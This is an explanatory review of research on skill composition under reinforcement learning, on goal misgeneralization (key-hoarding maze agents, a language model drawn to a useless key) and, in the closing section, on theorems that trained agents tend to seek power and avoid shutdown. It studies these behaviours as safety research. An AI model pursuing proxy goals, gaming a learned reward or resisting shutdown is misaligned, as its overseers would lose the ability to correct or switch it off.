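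Supervised training can also require composite examples. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), small transformers learned by ordinary supervised training to apply functions step by step. After training on 30 to 100 compositions, they handled 3,125 unseen ones almost perfectly. Transformers trained only on single functions did not generalize to compositions. LSTMs trained on the same compositions as the successful transformers also failed to generalize, so the benefit of composite examples depended on the architecture.

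The clearest exception comes from programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a language model trained on six families of basic problems learned to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing in a box. It then solved 60 to 70% of unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none before training. Combining skills may be easier in programs, because rotation and movement can each be a separate update in the same loop. Even a basic simulation combines several parts, such as motion and collisions, so the model did not learn its skills in complete isolation.

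Developers can create composite practice from problems they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Training with such pairs also helped on chains of three problems:

| Model size (weights) | Chains of three solved, trained on single problems | Chains of three solved, trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
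| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models in the middle column could already combine skills, so practice strengthened this ability rather than creating it. The pairs may also help by giving the model feedback on an intermediate step, since it can rarely get the second answer right without the first.

### What the model has to know first

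Practice on composite tasks can also come too early. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented biographies of people connected by 39 relations, such as spouse and business partner. Composite questions required the model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to combine facts it had learned in training with facts that appeared only in the prompt. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, the model might read who the editor is and recall the rest.

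Cheng and colleagues compared supervised training on composite questions with supervised training on recall questions and reading questions separately. They tested both models on composite questions of three kinds:

| Supervised training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Sequence with a relation absent from all training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
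| Composite questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model learned the sequences it saw in composite training much better than it learned a general way of following relations. An appendix to the paper gives 8% instead of 18% for what appears to be the same test, so there was a drop, but its size is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning reversed the ranking on unfamiliar relations. With 12,800 composite questions, it nearly doubled accuracy on all three kinds of question for the model that had learned recall and reading separately. It hardly helped models that had started out about as accurate after learning from a small amount of composite data. Models that had learned only recall or only reading also generalized poorly afterwards. Further supervised training on the same questions gave the best results on familiar sequences, but less than half the accuracy of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar relations.

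Learning the separate skills first also reduced the data needed. A model trained on about 91,000 questions for the separate skills and then on 12,800 composite questions, about 104,000 in total, roughly matched the average accuracy of one trained on the full composite set of about 181,000. After learning the separate skills, the model improved significantly with even 50 composite examples, whether it learned from them by reinforcement learning or by imitation.

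But the "atomic" questions in this experiment already have two to five steps each, so the model had practised chaining facts from memory and chaining facts from the prompt. It mainly had to learn to switch between the two. The result is therefore closer to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' than it first appears, because the supervised data here also contained a simpler form of composition.

Kong and colleagues seem to disagree with Cheng and colleagues about how best to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, models generalized better after supervised training on composite solutions than after training on single functions, even when the test was a single function. The overlap between supervised training and reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped least with unseen compositions when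 the supervised data already included every composition used in reinforcement learning, and most when the two stages shared none. Cheng and colleagues divided one set of composite questions between the stages, so their models had probably seen most sequences of relations before reinforcement learning began and had little left to learn from it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fully make up for skills missing from the supervised data. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of that data but included them in reinforcement learning, accuracy on unseen three-function problems reached 36%, compared with 55% when both stages covered every function.

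### Testing whether a skill is new

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts before training and once in three afterwards, its method may have been there all along. Researchers try to detect this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and an almost 100% chance in 1,000. If it has no chance on each attempt, more attempts don't help. So if reinforcement learning has only made existing solutions more likely, the model from before that training should catch up with the trained one as both get more attempts.

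Yue and colleagues (2025) observed such a narrowing gap, which they and others took as evidence that RLVR draws on reasoning the base model already has. Yuan and colleagues found the same on problems with one or two functions, where their model did well even before reinforcement learning. On longer chains, the gap widened. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons used problems the base models could already solve, so there was little need for the models to learn anything new during reinforcement learning.

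Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. When the model had first learned recall and reading separately, the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the version without it even at 512 attempts. When the model had first learned from composite questions, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts. The errors were consistent with this difference. In the first case, reinforcement learning moved the model's first mistake from 18.5% to 71.8% of the way through the chain of facts, and most mistakes became failures to recall a fact rather than to use the prompt. In the second case, reinforcement learning hardly changed the kind of error.

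Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the gap in pass@k between the trained and original models widens as k grows, that is weaker evidence of a new skill than it seems. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt on each problem from 0.01% to 4%. The gap is about 4 points at one attempt and about 90 at 1,024, because the original model still solves only about one problem in ten. With a million attempts, both models would solve nearly every problem. Pass@1024 can therefore show that successes were very rare before training, but not that there were none. A high pass@k can also come from luck. In arithmetic modulo 11, a model that guesses at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts.

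Kong and colleagues describe how a rare behaviour can become common. Suppose a model applies both functions in only 10% of its attempts and gets half of these right, while its other attempts are right 5% of the time by luck. Attempts that apply both functions then make up 53% of the correct ones. Training that favours correct attempts therefore favours applying both functions, and the effect builds up over many updates. The effect doesn't occur if the model never applies both functions, or if applying both doesn't improve its chances of being right.

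This may reconcile the two sides. Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes succeeded on pairs of functions before reinforcement learning, so the reward could strengthen something it already did. Because the same weights handle longer chains, the strengthened behaviour also appeared on those, where the model had almost never succeeded. On this account, reinforcement learning amplifies a skill on easy problems, which makes hard ones solvable in practice. Whether solving the hard problems counts as a new skill depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues count it because they define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities.

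### Subgoal setting as a habit

Breaking a problem into intermediate goals can also be a habit that applies across tasks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies this habit along with backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), verification (checking a result) and working backwards from the target. With the same reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown, the model Qwen-2.5-3B improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen showed these habits before the training, while Llama largely lacked them.

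Gandhi and colleagues then *primed* Llama by first training it on examples of the habits. The same reinforcement learning as before could now strengthen those habits, and Llama matched or overtook Qwen. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama had mainly lacked the habits, not knowledge of the answers.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer a reason why such habits can become more frequent during training. In their main experiment, the supervised solutions either worked forwards from the start of an arithmetic problem or backwards from its end. Forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and backwards suits those that ask for the starting number. They trained models on one method or on a random mixture of both, then gave them reinforcement learning on longer problems:

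| Methods in the supervised data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned within about 40 steps to use whichever suited the problem. No model developed the method it lacked. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems suit working forwards, the share of forward solutions rose to match. A habit such as backtracking may likewise become more common because it suits the training problems, without the model learning anything new about how to do it.

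Selection accounts for only part of the gain, because the model that knew only the backward method also improved, from 39% to 96% on the problems that suit that method. This required training on harder problems than those in the supervised data, since reinforcement learning on problems of the original length made both single-method models slightly worse.

Some arrangements of subgoals are harder for a model to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. For the numbers 8, 2, 7 and 3 and the target 24, the solution (8 − 2) × (7 − 3) has two branches of equal size, which give 6 and 4. The solution 2 × (8 + (7 − 3)) is a deeper, unbalanced tree in which each calculation after the first uses the result of the one inside it.

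Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. They also solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they hadn't seen, which suggests that they reused smaller calculations instead of memorizing whole solutions. Among equally deep trees, models remained unreliable on those that lean to the right, like the second example, probably because a model writes from left to right. In a right-leaning expression, it has to write "2 ×" before the calculation that makes 2 useful, so it must plan that subgoal in advance.

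### When combining skills works

All the experiments are consistent with the view that reinforcement learning works best when the model already has the separate skills and sometimes combines them correctly. The model can get the experience it needs in combining skills from two-part examples in supervised data, from easy composite problems in reinforcement learning, or perhaps from code and text in pretraining. Researchers still disagree about how much of this experience it needs. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning at a larger scale could teach the separate skills and their combination together.

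The new combinations also stay fairly close to the old ones. Models extended chains by a few steps, mixed familiar operations and applied familiar relations in a new order. When the solution needed a qualitatively different approach, accuracy stayed near zero in both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*. Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion weights. In a pilot study of language models that call external tools, He and colleagues found preliminary signs that practising single steps helps less with whole tasks than practising whole tasks helps with single steps.

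## Keys and chests: a means pursued as an end

An agent that has learned to fetch keys may keep fetching them when it has no use for them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes that contain keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over. If it holds a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but not for collecting keys.

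In training, every maze had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent always ran out of keys first. It could do well by collecting every key it saw and visiting a chest now and then. Langosco and colleagues tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent routinely put keys first, but they give no counts.

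They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was for. This other goal is a *proxy goal*, which produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that got stuck in the new mazes would have failed differently, by losing its skills. The reward for opening chests was correct throughout, so nobody had misspecified the task.

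Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent's skills to work in new levels, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new situation. Most complex tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends largely on which goal the learner's inductive bias favours.

### How a key comes to be worth 0.90

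Suppose opening a chest earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and an agent with one key will open a chest ten steps from now. The value of its current state is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The agents learned with PPO, which, like DreamerV3, trains a critic to predict future reward. After enough such episodes, the critic predicts about 0.90 as soon as the agent has the key, even though getting the key earns no reward.

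This estimate also trains the policy. Suppose the agent is one step away from a key, and the critic predicts only 0.50 because the agent often walks past keys. If the agent picks up the key, the next prediction is 0.90, which one step of discounting barely changes. The action turned out about 0.40 better than expected, so training makes it more probable, even though any reward is still ten steps away.

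Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they are a less sparse goal than chests, while collecting them still correlates with reward in training. An agent wandering at random gets a key whenever it walks over one, but it opens a chest only if it already has a key.

The value of a key depends on the chests that are left, but training gives the agent no reason to learn this. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, an agent that has opened two chests can hold at most three keys, and eight chests remain. However it plays, it never holds more keys than there are chests left. A critic that counts only keys therefore predicts the reward from opening chests as well as one that also counts chests. The table shows what the keys in hand are worth if the agent needs ten steps to reach each chest:

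| Keys held | Chests left | Actual value | Estimate from keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.46 |

The two estimates differ only in the last row, which describes a case that can't occur in training. By the time it occurs in the test, the agent has stopped learning.

Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour reduces a later reward by only 5%, compared with almost 40% at 0.99. Collecting every key first is therefore only a small mistake if the agent still gets to the chests in time. The episodes in which the agent tried to reach its own inventory are stronger evidence that it wasn't simply trying to open chests, because it lost the whole reward for the remaining chests.

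This account explains how a critic could come to overvalue surplus keys, but a policy doesn't always follow its critic. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic's estimates were highest near the end, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic valued being at the wall. The researchers made this comparison only in CoinRun, so the keys-and-chests agent may have learned to approach keys without its critic valuing the surplus ones.

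### A goal or a habit

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or its skills have broken down. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were trying to reach some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were a simple device that responds in a fixed way to what is in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

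They tried this in a small grid with paths generated by rule. When the goal moved but the path still led to its old position, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the path was goal-directed. For a policy that knew only one route and otherwise moved at random, it gave 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and requires a list of possible goals, so the claim that the maze agent pursues keys is based on observing its behaviour.

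The agent found its way to keys through mazes it had not seen before, which rules out a memorised route but not a reflex to approach any key in view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a system if its behaviour in a given setting amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. By this definition, the agent pursues keys as an end, but the evidence doesn't show that it values them as a person might.

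### When training can't tell a proxy from the goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how many surplus-key mazes training would need. They call a level, such as a maze, *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, and *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. A maze with many surplus keys is usually distinguishing, because an agent that collects them all delays opening the chests.

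Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. Let ε be the optimisation error, which is how far a trained policy's average reward may fall short of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average reward in training,
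- pursues the proxy perfectly after training, and
- then falls more than βC short of the best possible reward.

A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α. For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best average reward. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, a policy that passed training can lose more than 0.45 of a possible 1.

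The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the analysis. The same reasoning also gives a rough limit on how common distinguishing levels can be before such a policy fails training. A policy that loses at least C in every distinguishing level has an average loss of at least αC, so it can't pass training once α is larger than ε/C. In the example, this happens when more than 4% of levels are distinguishing.

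### Minimax regret and its limits

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare levels have little effect on what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. *Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent hoards keys, the adversary should find mazes with surplus keys, and hoarding then lowers the agent's reward in most of its training.

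In the idealised case, this guarantees that the agent does well. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can in principle play every level perfectly, with no regret. A policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and so in any mixture of levels it meets later. The guarantee can be weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. It also requires that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

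An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret could choose mazes in which walls surround every chest. No policy can earn reward in these mazes, so the agent would learn nothing from them. An adversary that looks for high regret leaves them out because the agent's regret there is 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in a version of keys and chests on a 13-by-13 grid, with at most 128 steps per episode. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10%. The share needed varies between tasks. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually had cheese on it, 1% was enough, and in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in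 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization.

The most successful adversary, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes small random changes to them to produce similar ones. When a separate program calculated the regret by solving each maze exactly, ACCEL prevented the problem in keys and chests and two other environments at every share above 0 that the researchers tested.

Few real tasks have a program that can calculate the best possible reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried estimating regret as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training. The estimate fails because an agent that hoards keys rarely discovers how many chests it could have opened. If a level has three chests and the agent always opens exactly one, the estimated regret is 0, although the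 true regret is about 2. In a level with ten chests, where the agent once opened three and now averages two, the estimate is 1. The adversary then selects the second level over the first, even though the agent learns nothing about surplus keys from it.

The adversary also has to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's random changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the method became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer, except when it used exact regret. When the changes could create such levels, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mixture contained none. A designer who doesn't know the proxy in advance would have to allow a wide range of changes and hope that some produce levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal.

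### Shields in short and long episodes

Training can also lack distinguishing situations because episodes end too soon. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, so shields are useful only while there are monsters.

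Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields to apples does well during them. Shah and colleagues then tested all the agents for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed every monster, a situation that the agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen. These agents kept collecting shields, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained for 200 steps.

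The agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. Once the monsters had gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. The agents trained in short episodes lacked experience of a world without monsters. Too little training overall doesn't explain their behaviour, because every group trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had stopped improving.

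The agents' goal was also partly right. They ate apples, and their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to learn the right goal, since apples earned points and shields never did, but the agents could do well without using it.

In keys and chests, the experimenters changed the mazes, but here the agents created the new situation themselves by destroying the monsters. An agent that becomes good at using a subgoal can therefore create conditions in which the subgoal stops being useful.

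### When the reward itself includes the means

The reward was correct in all these experiments. Marklund and colleagues study a reward function that is wrong because it includes some of the value of a means. In their three-state model, even a small reward for the means keeps the agent from moving on to the end, and including a little of that value is enough to create such a reward.

Suppose the agent has to wait 100 steps on average before it can move to the means. The step at the means gives a reward of −1, and the step at the end gives a reward of 100 and sends the agent back to wait. A full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Being at the means is almost as valuable as being at the end (about 97 versus 99, relative to the waiting state), because the end is only one step away.

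Now mix the true reward with a little of this value, in the form

training reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of mixing, unrelated to the share of levels above. With β = 0.03, the training reward is about 1.9 at the means and 100 at the end. A full round then earns about 1.0 per step, while staying at the means earns 1.9 per step. Even this little mixing makes staying at the means forever the best policy for the training reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, if the reward at the end is large enough and the wait is long enough.

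The result depends on two features of the environment. The agent can't return to the end often, and it can stay at the means or return to it without limit. A maze with keys lacks the second feature, since the agent can pick up each key only once.

Designers sometimes reward a means on purpose to speed up learning, which reward shaping can do safely. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a program learns from human choices. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the program assumes they prefer the clip containing more reward. But people also consider where each clip leads. If every clip shows a single step from the same starting point, and people take the future into account in the way the model assumes, then the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so the program treats the means entirely as an end.

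Similarly, in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. The reward function apparently rewarded it for being about to make progress.

Marklund and colleagues' theorems concern which policy is best for a given reward function. They don't predict what a network will learn from a correct reward function, so they can't explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent hoards keys. An agent that maximises a faulty reward is doing what it was trained to do, and correcting the reward would solve the problem, but the reward in keys and chests was already correct.

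### A language model and a useless key

Language models can show the same pattern without any reward from the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten examples of simple sums with two unknown values. In each example, the computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but because every example included a question, the examples were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking at least once.

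In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and had it choose one move at a time towards a goal square. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. Others had a key but no door. A third type had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers compared these grids with the same grids without the key.

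| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model had no trouble using a key as a means. When the key was useless, the model usually left it alone. About 97% of its moves were correct, but 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two paths were equally good, the model passed the key in about two thirds of runs, while an indifferent agent would do so about half the time. An existing preference for that path could explain part of this difference. The difference in success between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance.

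Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games because of the text it trained on, and that the prompt's instructions don't always override this association. They didn't test this explanation. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which might have suggested that a key mattered.

This is weaker evidence of a means becoming an end than the maze agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues did not train the model on the task, so nobody can compare its training situations with the test or say which reward made keys attractive. Some of its mistakes may also come from representing the grid inaccurately. In grids without keys, the researchers used probes to reconstruct where the model placed itself and the goal, and on average 58% of its mistaken moves would have been correct if those positions had been right.

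### Two goals in sequence

Language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, so a goal from one stage may still affect behaviour after the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with small agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with a different goal object, and each stage lasted 3 million steps.

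Brown and Young analysed 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, even though many of the objects had never been a goal for it. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs.

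The scores also revealed how the two stages interact:

- Agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal had neither.
- If both goals had a feature in common, such as being red, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage.
- They then valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they would have without the common one.

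The last effect resembles the race between pathways in Saxe and colleagues' networks. An agent that already approaches red objects can reach a red ring without learning anything about rings, so little error remains for training to correct. For the same reason, swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

To predict these patterns, Brown and Young represented each agent by a few numbers for how much it values different features, then simulated how training would change those numbers. With only a few adjustable settings, the simulation predicted the agents' choices well, including for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it.

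An agent might likewise keep valuing keys after a later stage of training in which it no longer needs them. Brown and Young's experiment doesn't test this directly, because each object was the rewarded goal of its stage and never a means to something else. Also, in the training sequences behind these three findings, the second-stage maze contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing the old one. A closer test would first train an agent to fetch keys for locked doors, then leave the doors open and scatter keys where collecting them slows the agent down.

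## Avoiding shutdown: a subgoal that would help with almost any goal

An agent has to stay switched on for almost any task that takes time, whereas a key helps only where there are locks. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that some subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring money, tools and other resources, help with almost any final goal. If this holds for trained systems, avoiding shutdown would be the most widely reusable subgoal, and an agent could learn it without being rewarded for it specifically.

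Mathematical results show that in certain simplified environments, avoiding shutdown is the best choice for most goals. It is much less certain that training produces agents that avoid shutdown, because training doesn't pick goals at random.

### Power as average value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they consider many possible reward functions, calculate how much reward the best policy for each one could collect from that state, and take the average:

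power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the discount per step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and earns that state's reward, which is 0.5 on average, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either earns the higher of the two rewards, which averages 0.67. With four states to choose from, the average rises to 0.8.

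Suppose that shutdown is one of four end states an agent can reach, and that their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent, meaning one that maximises its average reward over an endless future, goes to the best state and stays there. It therefore avoids shutdown in three draws out of four. With 100 end states, it avoids shutdown in 99 draws out of 100. The agent does this without any particular dislike of shutdown, because the other end states outnumber it.

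How often an agent avoids shutdown depends on how much it values later rewards. If the other three end states lie beyond a corridor, an agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor, so it avoids shutdown in only half of the draws.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of redistributing its values among the states, so their theorems don't require random rewards. If the rewards for the four end states are 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of these. A patient agent avoids shutdown in the other 18.

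The same count applies to every other end state, since the agent is just as unlikely to settle in any particular one. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, whereas a robot can cross the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. In Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. A patient agent therefore avoids the nearest ghost under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

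In some environments, seeking power is not the best policy for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct one where gaining power is a detour under most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average, so a few very large values can raise it. They acknowledge that some redistributions may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions.

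### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the agent picks whichever has the highest reward. If the ghost has the highest reward, the agent dies, but swapping that reward with the cherry's or the apple's gives two new reward assignments under which the agent survives. Twice as many assignments therefore lead to survival as to death.

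The count also works for programs that don't maximise anything. Suppose a program has one setting, a number from 1 to 6, and runs into the ghost only when the number is 1. Five of its six settings then lead to survival. The argument fails only for programs that can't be redirected, such as one that runs into the ghost whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it to another one. An algorithm that explores several rooms might stay in the first because a key there gives more reward than a sword elsewhere, and swapping the two rewards would then make it leave. By the same reasoning, they argued in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe only because they couldn't learn the complex actions needed to prevent their own shutdown.

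Turner and Tadepalli say that this connection between capability and power-seeking is partly speculation. The theorem also counts possible settings without weighting them by how often developers use each one. They mention inductive bias only in passing, saying they expect it to keep an agent in the first room if its reward is the same whatever it collects.

### Goals that fit the training

Neither theorem accounts for what an agent has already learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent's action was the best one for that goal in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are training-compatible, because the coin was always at the end.

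They then place the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other new states. Since the agent never visited these states in training, their rewards can take any values and the goal will still be training-compatible. Suppose shutting down is best under one such goal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state gives a second compatible goal, under which continuing is better. If n states allow such a swap, each goal under which shutdown is best has n counterparts under which continuing is better. Avoiding shutdown is then best for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99.

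The swap works only for states that the agent can keep returning to, and only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, so the repeated visits to the other state must together be worth more than one immediate visit. Suppose an agent reaches a state on its fifth step and returns every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, these visits are worth about ten immediate ones, so the swap works, but it fails at 0.8 because they are worth less than half of one.

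Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a probability by assuming that each compatible goal is equally likely to result from training, which they present as a simplification. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it knows from training. A household robot that could refuse to shut down and return to its usual cleaning would not fit the model, because its training already limits how it can value those familiar states.

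### Why counting goals may mislead

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) mainly challenges the assumption of equal chances. Thorstad's example is a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. If training left behaviour in new situations completely open, each of these would be equally likely. But the person will almost certainly walk away, having learned not to steal, and adding more bad options hardly changes this. Neural networks also respond to general features of a situation, so what they learn in familiar states affects how they behave in new ones.

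This is the inductive bias the random draw leaves out. Brown and Young's maze agents had learned to value certain colours and shapes, so they chose fairly consistently between objects that had never been their goals. A language model that has learned to follow instructions may likewise treat a request to shut down as another instruction.

The inductive bias of training can easily matter more than the number of goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose there are four compatible goals, and only one favours shutdown. If all four are equally likely, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 75%. If training is 20 times as likely to produce the goal that favours shutdown as each of the others, the probability falls to 13%. If each of the others is 20 times as likely instead, it rises to 98%. So Thorstad's objection undermines the argument that avoidance is likely, but doesn't establish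 that avoidance is unlikely. Generalising from familiar features can also lead to unwanted behaviour, as it did in the agent that hoarded keys.

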